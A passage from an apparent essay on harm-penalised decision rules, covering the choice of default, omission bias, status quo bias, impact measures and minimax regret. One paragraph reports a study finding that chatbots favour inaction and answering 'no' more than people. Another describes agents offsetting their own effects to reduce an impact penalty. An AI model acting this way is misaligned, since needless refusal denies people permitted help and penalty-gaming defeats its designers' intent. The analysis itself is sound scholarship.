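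A *risk-averse* assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Suppose the multiple is 0.004. The clever trade has a variance of 100² = 10,000, so it is worth 110 − 40 = 70. Cancelling has no variance and is worth 80. The best way to scale the investment is to multiply it by 1.25, which is worth only 62.5, so the assistant cancels. If it is less averse to risk, it scales up the investment instead, by at least 1.6 when it is close to cancelling and by as much as 20 when it hardly minds risk. It never makes the clever trade at any level of risk aversion, even though the trade keeps the risk Alice had accepted and pays her $10 more.

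Variance does not show who caused a loss, and Richens and colleagues suggest that Alice may well mind losses caused by her assistant more than those caused by the market or her own choices. If the assistant cancelled an investment that would have paid off, for example, she would have a complaint against the assistant that she could not have against the market.

For the *harm-averse* assistant, multiplying by 20 is worth 2,000 − 158λ and the clever trade is worth 110, so it switches to the clever trade at a λ of about 12. Both choices raise Alice's expected return above $100. Cancelling is never attractive, because it costs her $20 on average and the assistant also counts the $51 of harm.

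The comparison is somewhat unfair to risk aversion. At λ = 10, a value that Richens and colleagues use for drug doses, the harm-averse assistant still multiplies the investment by 20, which gives Alice about a one-in-six chance of a loss that averages some $1,050. Somebody with $80 to invest might prefer the assistant that cancels. The harm-averse assistant takes this risk because the example values every dollar equally. If large losses hurt Alice more than proportionally, her utility function should reflect that, and the assistant would then be more careful. The example also gives the assistant information that a worst-case rule is meant to work without. As shown earlier, an assistant that knew only the distribution of returns would reject the clever trade at quite a low λ.

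### The golf clubs

The hardest objection to the definition of harm behind these rules is the *omission problem*. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happy. He would have been better off if she had given them to him, so by the bare counterfactual definition she has harmed him. Most people would say she has merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues answer by making "not giving" the default. Alice's action then matches the default, so its harm is zero whatever Bob prefers. If Alice is instead a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over. With a utility of 1 for having the clubs and 0 for not having them, her refusal does a harm of 1. Bob goes home without clubs in both stories. The default differs because we judge that Alice owes him the clubs only in the second, and that judgement has to come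 from outside the formula.

Joseph Raz, working in political philosophy, reached a similar view of omissions. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes his argument that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him. On his view, an omission harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he should then be, even if he is no worse off than before.

In Bradley's version of the problem, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Bradley finds it implausible that Batman has harmed Robin. He rejects the counterfactual definition of harm on the basis of this case and cases in which one harm prevents a worse one.

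Hanna defends the definition without choosing a default. He first asks what would have happened if Batman had not changed his mind. The answer depends on why Batman changed it. Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the counterfactual account, has a similar case in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie is selfish, his generous intention was unstable and he would probably have kept the hat sooner or later, so Jughead has lost nothing he was going to get. But suppose Archie keeps the hat because a fashion critic mocks it and he worries that Jughead will not like it. Without the critic, Jughead might well have got the hat. Hanna concedes that the definition makes Archie's change of mind harmful in such a case.

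Hanna then argues that this result is correct. The Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. But the Joker only has that effect because Batman changes his mind, and the change of mind affects Robin in exactly the same way. So if the Joker's act harms Robin, Batman's change of mind does too. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they tend to moralise harm. They are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or badly meant, and the Joker has bad intentions while Batman does not.

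Somebody might object that if Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, his change of mind would be a serious harm under the definition. Hanna replies that the harm would be large but would not matter much morally. He questions the common view that we always have strong, perhaps overriding, reasons not to harm people, and suggests that some harms may matter less than that view implies.

This reply preserves the definition of harm but weakens the case for the harm penalty. Subtracting λ times the harm is justified only if every unit of harm deserves extra weight, and there is no good reason to think so if harm includes failing to pass on an intended gift. A defender of the penalty can choose a default under which ordinary failures to benefit do not count as harm, but she must then justify that default. Or she can count them as harm, as Hanna does, but must then explain why λ should be above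 zero.

De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm* (2018), argues that Hanna's defence fails. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) finds another defence of the counterfactual account unsuccessful, this one by Neil Feit, who also gives harm a more limited role in moral theory. *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for a later proposal by Klocksiem about the golf clubs. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues more generally that in most ordinary cases of harm we cannot truly say that the victim would have been better off without it, nor that the victim would not have been. The formula of Richens and colleagues does not need a definite answer because it averages over what might have happened, but it does need probabilities, which a trial does not supply.

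Immerman would make doing nothing the default in every case, so that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing. This gives the expected answer about Batman, even if he gives the clubs to the Joker instead of keeping them. (Some other replies to the omission problem rely on Batman's not having acted, so they fail in this variant, where he clearly acts.) The account is less convincing about neglect. Suppose Bob adopts a dog and then neglects it. Neglecting a dog is a way of doing nothing to it, so Immerman has to call this a failure to benefit the dog rather than a harm. He adds that such failures can be very bad, especially when someone has failed to meet an obligation they took on. That is a fair answer in ethics, where other principles can condemn Bob, but a rule that penalised only harm, measured from inaction, would not penalise letting the dog starve.

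"Doing nothing" is also unclear when an agent does several things at once. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) describe a case in which Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. He would have kicked Brian even if he had not sung. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, because there would have been no kick, so Immerman's account implies that the *singing* harms him. If the kick were weaker and the song lovelier, the account would imply that the kick is harmless. Johansson and Risberg try several repairs and find counterexamples to some and little of interest in the others. The same difficulty could arise in judging whether one of two drugs that a doctor gave at once did harm. The comparison has to be with giving the other drug alone, not with inaction.

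### What the psychological experiments measure

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias by asking people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but can itself be fatal. They asked for the highest risk of death from the vaccine that people would accept. Any risk below 10 in 10,000 would leave a child safer, yet many people would accept only a much lower one.

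A harm penalty gives answers of the same kind. Suppose the vaccine kills r children in 10,000. It saves 10 − r children on balance, and all r whom it kills may be children who would otherwise have lived. The penalty rule therefore accepts the vaccine if 10 − r ≥ λr, which is the same as

r ≤ 10 / (1 + λ)

A parent who will accept a vaccine risk of up to 5 deaths in 10,000 decides as though λ were 1, and one who will accept only 2 decides as though it were 4. Hardly any of this caution can come from assuming the worst. If the two causes of death are independent, 99.9% of the children whom the vaccine kills would have lived without it, so the worst case is almost the same as the ordinary one. The experiment therefore shows how heavily people weigh harm from acting, not how they decide when they don't know what share of the victims would have lived otherwise.

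Ritov and Baron also tested a version of the vaccination choice in which some children belong to a high-risk group and parents cannot find out whether their own child does. People became more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall risk stayed the same. They seem to have been put off by a fact they could not learn, much as an unknown fact can count against acting under the worst-case rule. This is harder to justify in their case, though, because the overall risk already took the missing fact into account.

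If a parent wants her child to survive, it is hard to see her reluctance to vaccinate as anything but a mistake, since refusing the vaccine makes the child's death more likely. She may answer that she would be responsible for a death from the vaccine in a way that she would not be for a death from the disease. But then she is exposing her child to extra danger to avoid that responsibility. A doctor or a health authority has a better claim to that defence, because they are acting on strangers who have not agreed to the risk.

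Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed the finding in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). They argued that the earlier results depended on how the experimenters asked the question, and in their own experiments they found no general preference for omission. Baron and Ritov ran new experiments in 2004 and found the bias again, though not in everyone. The vaccination studies are well known, but this dispute weakens them as evidence of a bias.

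Judgements about other people give steadier results. For *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron wrote stories in which a person does harm or lets it happen, with the same motive and the same outcome. In one, a tennis player wants his rival to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish he knows will make the rival ill or says nothing while the rival orders it. Many people judged the recommendation worse, and they tended to think that an omission does not cause its outcome. In further experiments, people's judgements depended on whether the outcome would have occurred if the person had been absent, which is close to asking what would have happened under a default of inaction. Richens and colleagues cite a related finding by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich that people more readily attribute harm to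 an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis experiment, showing each person only one version of the story, and again found that people judged the act more harshly than the omission. Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples from 13 articles in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). They also saw some signs of publication bias. The effect was smaller for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame, and the findings on decisions are the most relevant here because a harm rule is supposed to guide decisions.

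In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested for status quo bias by asking people how they would invest an inheritance. Some read a neutral list of investments, while others read that most of the money was already in one of them. People chose an investment more often when they read that the money was already in it. In real choices of health plans and retirement funds, faculty members also tended to keep what they had. The preference found in the experiment is harder to defend than a dislike of harmful acts, because both groups had the same options and only the description of one as current differed.

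More recently, researchers have found omission bias in AI systems. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared several models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of a representative American sample. When weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both tendencies came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may behave differently.

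A person may keep the default because acting feels worse than not acting, and a chatbot may do so because of its training. A worst-case harm rule can produce the same refusals because it scores the default at zero. The rule would reject treatment 1 at λ = 2 even if no one had ever shown omission bias. Omission bias in some people also does not show that a high λ is wrong, since a person can reach a correct view through biased reasoning.

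The experiments do weaken one argument for the rule. Richens and colleagues appeal to the intuition that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2, and say that doctors share it. If this intuition comes from the same tendency that leads parents to refuse a vaccine that would make their children safer, it provides less support for giving harm extra weight. Defenders of the rule would then have to rely mainly on the argument from responsibility.

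### Reversing the default

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), proposed a way to detect status quo bias that applies to a formal rule as well as to a person. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, they ask her whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is about the best one, and Bostrom and Ord think she owes an explanation. If she has none, they suspect she prefers the present level only because it is the present level.

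In a hospital, the quantity could be the share of patients who receive treatment 1. Suppose the hospital treats a randomly chosen half of its patients, and its rule uses this practice as the default, with λ = 2. Treating everybody would raise survival from 65% to 80%, but the extra treatment could kill 10% of all patients. Since 2 × 10 is more than 15, the rule rejects the change. It also rejects treating nobody, which would lower survival to 50%. At any λ above 1.5, the rule keeps whatever share the hospital starts with, whether that is 10%, 50% or 90%.

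If the hospital's doctors claimed that treating half of the patients has the best consequences, they would badly fail Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Bostrom and Ord accept some reasons for favouring the status quo, such as the cost or risk of a transition. But the trial has already measured survival with and without treatment, and the example has no transition costs.

But a defender of the rule does not have to make that claim. The test is about consequences, and her reason for keeping the default is that either change could kill people who would otherwise have lived. Treating more patients might kill some who would have recovered untreated, and treating fewer would deny others a drug that would have saved them. If she thinks that harm needs more justification than benefit, she can consistently reject both changes.

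Her argument assumes that patients have some claim to the outcome they would have had under the default. A patient who is already recovering on a drug may well have a claim to keep receiving it. It is much harder to see what claim someone could have if they have not yet fallen ill and their treatment depends on a lottery the hospital has not yet held.

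## How the choice of baseline carries value judgements

A worst-case harm rule protects people's claim to the outcome they would have had under the default, so someone has to choose the default. Neither the trial data nor the harm formula can determine that choice. Critics object that the rule therefore treats a decision about what people are owed as a technical setting. The example with two treatments supports this objection, because if harm aversion is high enough, the rule keeps whichever option a hospital names as its default.

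### Making each option the default in turn

Survival is again 50% without treatment and 80% on either treatment. We set λ to 2, though any value above 1.5 leads to the same choices. The worst-case harm of an option is still the smaller of the survival rate under the default and the death rate under the option.

If the default is no treatment, each treatment is worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, as before. Giving no treatment is worth 0.5, so the hospital treats nobody.

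If the default is treatment 1, harm means that a patient dies when treatment 1 would have saved them. Half of the patients die untreated, and all of them could be among the 80% who would have lived on treatment 1. No treatment therefore has a worst-case harm of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. Treatment 2 has a worst-case harm of 0.2 and is worth 0.4. Treatment 1 now has no penalty and is worth 0.8, so the hospital gives treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, the values of the two treatments are swapped and the hospital gives treatment 2.

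| Default | Value of no treatment | Value of treatment 1 | Value of treatment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No treatment |
| Treatment 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Treatment 2 |

Out of 1,000 patients, 500 die in a hospital whose baseline is no treatment, and 200 die in each hospital whose baseline is one of the two treatments. The doctors in all three hospitals could have read the same trial report, chosen the same λ and agreed that only survival matters. More evidence of the same kind would not lead them to the same decision, because each hospital is applying the rule correctly.

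Some defaults are harder to dislodge than others. If λ is below 1.5, a hospital that starts from no treatment will treat, and the default then matters only for the choice between two drugs with the same survival rate. A hospital that starts from a treatment would not switch to no treatment at any value of λ, because no treatment has a lower survival rate and a larger penalty.

Part of the problem is not knowing who would be harmed. As shown earlier, a hospital that knew the causal model of Richens and colleagues would choose treatment 1 over no treatment at any λ. But if the hospital already used treatment 2, it would keep using it even with this knowledge, because switching to treatment 1 would harm 16% of patients without improving survival. Full knowledge therefore rules out no treatment, the worst of the three choices, but the choice between the two treatments still depends on the default.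 This means the critics' objection applies to the harm penalty itself, as well as to its worst-case version.

### The doctor and the bystander

Richens and colleagues accept that the default can reflect a duty. In the two cases described earlier, the doctor's default is treatment 1, because guidelines require it, and the bystander's default is no treatment, because the bystander has no duty of care.

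The trial data alone are enough to distinguish the bystander from the doctor. The bystander's harm is zero in every model. The doctor's harm is at least 0.3, because survival is 30 percentage points lower without treatment 1 than with it, and could be as high as 0.5. At λ = 2, leaving the patient untreated is therefore worth 0.5 for the bystander and between −0.1 and −0.5 for the doctor, although both do the same thing to the same patient.

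Suppose that the doctor and the bystander could both give treatment 1 and both consulted the worst-case rule before acting. Under the rule, the doctor should treat, but the bystander should walk on, because for him treating is worth 0.4 and leaving is worth 0.5. Many people would agree that the doctor has a stricter duty. But someone had to establish that duty before the calculation, and it entered the calculation only through the choice of the default action, ā.

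Guidelines do not remove the need for this judgement. A panel that wrote the guidelines using the same rule, with λ = 2 and no treatment as the default, would have rejected treatment 1, so guidelines that require it must be based on another standard, perhaps expected survival or a lower λ. A doctor who uses them as her default adopts that standard, and applying the rule then mostly leads her to follow it.

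Richens and colleagues also describe a doctor who follows guidelines recommending treatment 2, after which the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If following the guidelines were the default, the harm would be zero. They instead use no treatment as the default, because the question "Was the patient harmed by receiving this treatment?" seems to be about what the drug did, regardless of what the doctor was expected to do. So guidelines supply the default when a doctor fails to treat but not when a recommended drug kills someone, and the choice of comparison depends on how the question is worded. This is a sensible way to interpret questions about a death that has already happened, but it is less useful to a doctor deciding what to prescribe, who has no such question to interpret.

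Richens and colleagues call the freedom to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault". They offer no general method for choosing it and leave the choice to the practitioner.

Their analogy with treatment effects works when the aim is to describe what a treatment does, but not when the aim is to choose one. Compared with no treatment, each treatment raises survival by 30 points. Compared with treatment 1, no treatment lowers survival by 30 points and treatment 2 makes no difference. Changing the baseline changes these numbers but not the ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from every option. Changing the default in a harm penalty subtracts different amounts from different options, which is why each row of the table above ranks a different option first. An odd choice of default may therefore lead a hospital to give its patients a different treatment, or none.

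### Where the zero point goes

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a maximin policy still has a default, even if the decision-maker never names one, because the utility assigned to untreated patients sets it. The two treatments illustrate this.

The weights on harm and benefit determine only how much difference treatment makes to each kind of patient. With λ = 2 and no cost of treatment, treatment makes a difference of +1 to a patient it saves, −3 to a patient it kills, and 0 to everyone else. Maximin also depends on how good or bad it is to leave each patient untreated, which these weights do not determine.

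One answer is that leaving a patient untreated always counts as zero. Let H again be the share of patients who would live untreated and die on the treatment, which for either treatment lies between 0 and 0.2. The treatment saves a share of 0.3 + H, so treating everybody is worth

(0.3 + H) − 3H = 0.3 − 2H

This could be as low as −0.1. Treating nobody is worth exactly zero, so the maximin policy is to treat nobody. Judging policies against a baseline of never treating must give the same result, because that baseline is always worth zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

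Another answer is that leaving a patient untreated counts as −1 if treatment would have saved her and as +3 if treatment would have killed her. All treated patients now count as zero. For example, a patient whom the treatment saves goes from −1 to 0, which is still a difference of +1. Treating nobody is worth

3H − (0.3 + H) = 2H − 0.3

which could be as low as −0.3. Treating everybody is worth exactly zero, so the maximin policy is to treat everybody. This is the policy judged against always treating.

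| Zero point | Decision | Value if H = 0 | Value if H = 0.2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients count as zero | Treat | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Untreated patients count as zero | Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treated patients count as zero | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treated patients count as zero | Do not treat | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

For any H, the gap between treating and not treating is the same under both zero points. Treating is better by 0.3 if H is 0 and worse by 0.1 if H is 0.2. Anybody who knew H would therefore make the same decision with either zero point. Maximin gives opposite answers because it compares the worst case for one option with the worst case for the other, and the zero point determines which option's value depends on the unknown H.

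Some changes to the zero point do not affect the decision. If every patient who would survive untreated counts for one more point, whatever the doctor does, both options gain 0.5. The trial shows how many such patients there are, so this adds no uncertainty. The zero point matters when it depends on a comparison between the patient's two potential outcomes, as it does when a doctor is penalised for failing to save someone.

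Neither zero point is clearly neutral. Counting a preventable death as a loss treats the patient as having a claim to the treatment, and counting it as zero denies her that claim. Ben-Michael and colleagues have a practical reason for considering both comparison policies. When decisions are not tailored to individual patients, everyone usually gets the same one, so one of the two policies is often the existing standard of care. When they applied their method to real patients who might undergo right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended policy varied substantially with both the comparison policy and the weight on harm.

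### What each baseline presupposes

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, tries to narrow the choice by asking what any good baseline must do. He starts with the simplest candidate, the person's condition before the act. Suppose a treatment slows a patient's decline from a disease but does not stop it. She is worse off after the treatment than before, so by this baseline the treatment harmed her, even though the disease caused the decline. Immerman concludes that a baseline should hold outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

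One way to hold them constant is to ask what would have happened if the agent had not performed the act. In an example Immerman takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight, who is in anger management, chokes a philosopher named Phil. Without the techniques he has learned, he would have dismembered Phil. Phil is better off choked than dismembered, so by this baseline the choking did not harm him. Immerman thinks the problem is that dismemberment is not a neutral point of comparison. By the same baseline, a careless doctor who gave a damaging dose of a drug would not have harmed her patient if she would otherwise have given a fatal one.

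Making the required act the baseline solves this problem, since Knight was required to leave Phil alone. But Immerman describes a parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it from attacking a toddler. The parent was obliged to throw the rock, so by this baseline the injured dog has suffered no harm. Someone can also break an obligation without doing harm, as when he does less for his in-laws than he promised his spouse but still leaves them better off. For Immerman, harming and breaking an obligation are independent, and a baseline has to reflect that. He notes that a police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" denies having harmed a man, while one who says he was only doing what he was supposed to do offers an excuse for the harm.

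Immerman's baseline is doing nothing to the person. On his account, the doctor who fails to treat the patient may have done something terrible, but she has not harmed the patient any more than the bystander has. Immerman keeps the doctor's duty to treat separate from harm, while Richens and colleagues include it in the default. A decision rule that used his baseline would need a further term for that duty, and the weight on that term would be as open to dispute as the choice of default.

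Using inaction as the baseline assumes that leaving people to the disease, or to whatever else would have happened to them, needs no justification. It also assumes that we can tell what counts as inaction. Immerman admits that nearly everything we do affects others slightly, since even breathing in a shared room uses up some of the oxygen. He suggests that "doing nothing" could mean either doing virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting anyone, and does not choose between them. Only the first could be used in the harm formula, because the second already requires a measure of harm.

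Whether an act counts as harm also depends on how long the inaction in the baseline lasts. Immerman compares an act with doing nothing during the time the act took. If a patient needs a drug from an infusion pump to stay alive, a nurse can end the treatment by switching the pump off or by not refilling it. Switching it off counts as harm under Immerman's timing, because the pump would have kept running if she had done nothing at that moment. Not refilling it is doing nothing, so it does not count as harm, although the patient dies either way. If the baseline were instead inaction since the patient arrived, there would have been no infusion, and switching the pump off would not count as harm either.

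"No treatment" can also be ambiguous in a trial. Richens and colleagues imagine one in which untreated participants receive additional care. The treatment looks less beneficial against a baseline that includes this extra care than against a baseline with only the care that treated patients receive. Richens and colleagues think people who ask how beneficial the treatment is usually want the comparison without the extra care, but a patient choosing between the treatment and the extra care would want the comparison that includes it.

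Current practice is usually easier to identify, because a hospital can look up what it does. Using it as the baseline assumes that patients have a claim to the treatment they already get, or that past decisions were good enough to deserve protection. Neither assumption is obviously true when the practice arose by chance. Since the rule keeps whichever of the two treatments a hospital already gives, a patient's treatment could depend on which drug reached her local hospital first.

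Instead of picking one default, one could also assign each option the largest harm it has under any possible default. Richens and colleagues mention this approach but do not find it desirable in any of their examples. On the trial data, giving no treatment has a worst-case harm of 0.5, because everyone who dies untreated might have lived on one of the treatments. Each treatment has a worst-case harm of 0.2. At λ = 2, giving no treatment is worth −0.5 and each treatment is worth 0.4, so the hospital treats. This removes the pull towards inaction, because no option is assigned zero harm merely for being the default.

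But taking the worst case over all defaults also removes the preference for treatment 1. Even someone who knew the causal model would give each treatment a harm of 0.16, the share of patients who would die on that treatment but live on the other. It also presupposes that people have a claim to the best of what is available, which makes the bystander as harmful as the doctor. And an option's harm can change even when its effects do not. If someone invented a drug that saved every patient, the harm of treatment 1 would rise from 0.16 to 0.2, because all of the 20% who die on it would have lived on the new drug.

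### A default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being below which a person may count as harmed. On their definition, an act harms someone if she ends up below that level and choosing the act over some alternative caused her to have this outcome instead of a better one. The causal condition is needed because the default level may be out of reach. For some diseases, surgery can bring only temporary relief. If the default is a healthy life, even a successful operation leaves the patient below it, but it would be wrong to say that the surgeon harmed her.

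A default level of utility is no easier to choose than a default action. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who planned to tip a waiter but decides to keep the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they think it reasonable to set the default at receiving a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is not receiving one, so there is no harm. The causal model and the utilities can be the same in both places, so the different judgements about harm come from the default.

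Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting the default, and they regard disagreement about it as part of disagreement about harm. Suppose a hospital uses an automated system to look for brain tumours in scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have led to. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default, but it doesn't settle which default is right.

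Beckers and colleagues argue against default actions with the example of a doctor who prescribes a medication to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They think the most obvious default here is what the doctor actually did, since Richens and colleagues themselves use clinical guidelines as a default. The harm measured against that default is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. A default utility avoids this result because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

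Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. If treatment 1 were unavailable, treatment 2 might well be morally preferable because it saves more patients than no treatment, but it would still have an expected harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment. They add that one can construct similar counterexamples to a default utility by setting it at the wrong level.

This answers the objection that their formula cannot detect the harm, but it does not settle which default a doctor should use before prescribing. Comparing her options with the guidelines penalises failing to treat but not deaths caused by the recommended drug, while comparing them with no treatment does the reverse. To penalise both, she would have to combine the two defaults and decide how much weight to give each.

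Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample to default utilities. Alice steals Bob's only dollar, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $1. If the default is the dollar Bob started with, he ends up at the default and Alice has not harmed him. For the theft to count as a harm of $1, the default would have to be at least $2, which is more than Bob ever had. If Alice stole more and Eve replaced it, the default would have to be higher still. If the default is instead the *action* of not stealing, and Eve's gift is held fixed, the harm is the amount stolen.

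A default utility would change what the worst-case rule does in the treatment example. If the default utility is set at survival, everyone who dies may count as harmed, provided some alternative would have saved them. The worst-case harm is again 0.5 for no treatment and 0.2 for each treatment, so the hospital treats at any λ. The two treatments also tie again, even when the causal model is known.

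One could restore the preference for treatment 1 by leaving treatment 2 off the list of alternatives when judging treatment 1, and vice versa. Beckers and colleagues recognise that choosing which alternatives to list also requires judgement. In one of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm in the process. Whether the rescue harmed Betty depends partly on whether the model includes a way of rescuing her without breaking her arm, and they think reasonable people could disagree about that. In the treatment example, restricting the list to no treatment would in effect bring back a default action.

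### Baselines in AI impact measures

AI safety researchers faced the same choice when they designed *impact measures*, which penalise an AI agent for changing its environment more than its task requires. The penalty measures this change from a baseline state. The baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen, because specifying the latter would take human input for every new environment. Even so, the common baselines encourage different behaviour.

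The simplest baseline is the starting state. It has the same flaw that Immerman found in comparing a patient with her earlier condition, because the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere with other processes, for instance by stopping people from moving things around in a room.

An *initial inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Changes that would have happened anyway no longer count against the agent. But suppose its task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. Once the agent has collected its reward for removing the vase, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which designers call *offsetting*.

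Offsetting is sometimes what people want. If the agent has to open the front door on its way to a shop, an initial inaction baseline encourages it to close the door behind it.

A *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Using it removes the incentive to put the vase back, but also the incentive to close the door, because an open door is part of the baseline once the agent has opened it. The consequences can be worse when an agent is driving towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent was penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated, and braking does not cancel that penalty. Doing nothing now means hitting the pedestrian, so the collision has become the default, and braking may bring a further penalty because it departs from that default. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car would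 never have moved, so hitting the pedestrian would still count as impact and the agent would have a reason to stop.

One proposed remedy is to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the reward. If the agent earns a reward for as long as the vase is intact, and not just for taking it off the belt, the agent loses more than it gains by putting it back. The agent still has a reason to close the door, because leaving it open earns no reward. When writing the reward, the designer then has to decide which effects belong to the task and which the agent should undo.

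## Measuring regret instead of harm against a default

Whichever default a hospital chooses, a worst-case harm rule guards against wrongly departing from it but not wrongly keeping it. Many economists and statisticians who study treatment choice prefer *minimax regret*, which counts both mistakes. Using minimax regret changes the answer in the treatment example, though less than one might hope.

### Savage's complaint about maximin

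The harm penalty is an instance of maximin because it ranks actions by the lowest harm-penalised value that any model allows. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended maximin to people who cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, recounts that Leonard Savage replied in 1951 by calling the criterion "ultrapessimistic". Savage complained that it can require people to act as though they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they collect.

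Manski showed in 2004 that this happens with trial data. Suppose an existing drug is known to save 50% of patients, while a new drug might save any share. Before the trial, a doctor has to commit to a rule for using its results. She considers a rule of switching to the new drug only if all ten patients who receive it survive. If the new drug really saves 40%, all ten will survive in about one in 10,000 trials, and she will then switch to a worse drug. Her patients' expected survival rate is therefore very slightly below 50%. If she never switches, it is exactly 50% however good or bad the new drug is. Under maximin, she should never switch, and even a trial of 10,000 patients would not change this, because the chance of a misleading result never reaches zero.

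This result assumes that the doctor knows how good the existing drug is and that the new drug might be worse. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) gives a more general condition. Keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin rule if the status quo's worst outcome is possible in a state where the new policy is no better. No rule can beat the status quo there, so no rule can guarantee more than that worst outcome, which keeping the status quo already guarantees. The condition would fail if, for example, the existing drug did badly only against a resistant strain that the new drug cured.

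If the doctor knows neither drug's survival rate, and either might save nobody, the lowest possible survival rate is zero whatever she does. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that every rule is then typically a maximin rule. In that case maximin favours neither the status quo nor any alternative.

All of this concerns sampling error, which the earlier examples ignored by treating the survival rates as known. A hospital that applies a harm penalty after the trial uses the data. At λ = 1, it accepts a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80% and rejects one that raises it to 60%. But Manski's result would apply in full if the hospital had to choose its rule before the trial and judged every rule by its worst loss compared with never treating. Never treating would have a loss of zero, and any other rule might by chance lead the hospital to use a harmful treatment.

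Minimax regret can also ignore the data, though in different circumstances. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) shows that the minimax regret rule is often close to choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial. But as Manski explains, Stoye also found that the rule ignores the trial entirely when patients differ in a continuous characteristic, such as exact blood pressure, and nothing is assumed about how the effect of treatment varies with it. No future patient has exactly the same blood pressure as anyone in the trial, so the trial results don't bear on her treatment. A doctor can avoid this by assuming that similar patients respond similarly, or by sorting patients into a few groups. Under maximin, the doctor with the known drug can avoid ignoring the data only by ruling out in advance that the new drug is worse.

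### Counting both mistakes

Let V(a; M) be the expected harm-penalised utility of action a in model M, which is its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm. The *regret* of a in M is the amount by which it falls short of the best available action in the same model:

R(a; M) = max over b of V(b; M) − V(a; M)

The minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest regret over the model set is smallest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) likens an action's largest regret to the largest bill a policymaker might face if she had to compensate everybody she gave the wrong treatment.

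With one treatment and no treatment as the default, treating is better than not treating by p1 − p0 − λH, where H is again the share of patients who would live untreated and die on the treatment. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits on H. If the hospital treats, its regret is largest when H = U, and is then λU − (p1 − p0). If it does not treat, its regret is largest when H = L, and is then (p1 − p0) − λL. (If either number is negative, the corresponding regret is zero and the choice is obvious.) Treating has the smaller maximum regret if

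λU − (p1 − p0) ≤ (p1 − p0) − λL

which rearranges to

p1 − p0 ≥ λ × (L + U) / 2

The hospital should therefore treat if the gain in survival is at least λ times the midpoint of the harm bounds. For either treatment in the running example, the harm lies between 0 and 0.2, so the midpoint is 0.1. The gain is 0.3, so the rule accepts the treatment up to λ = 3, while the rule with never treating as its default accepts it only up to λ = 1.5.

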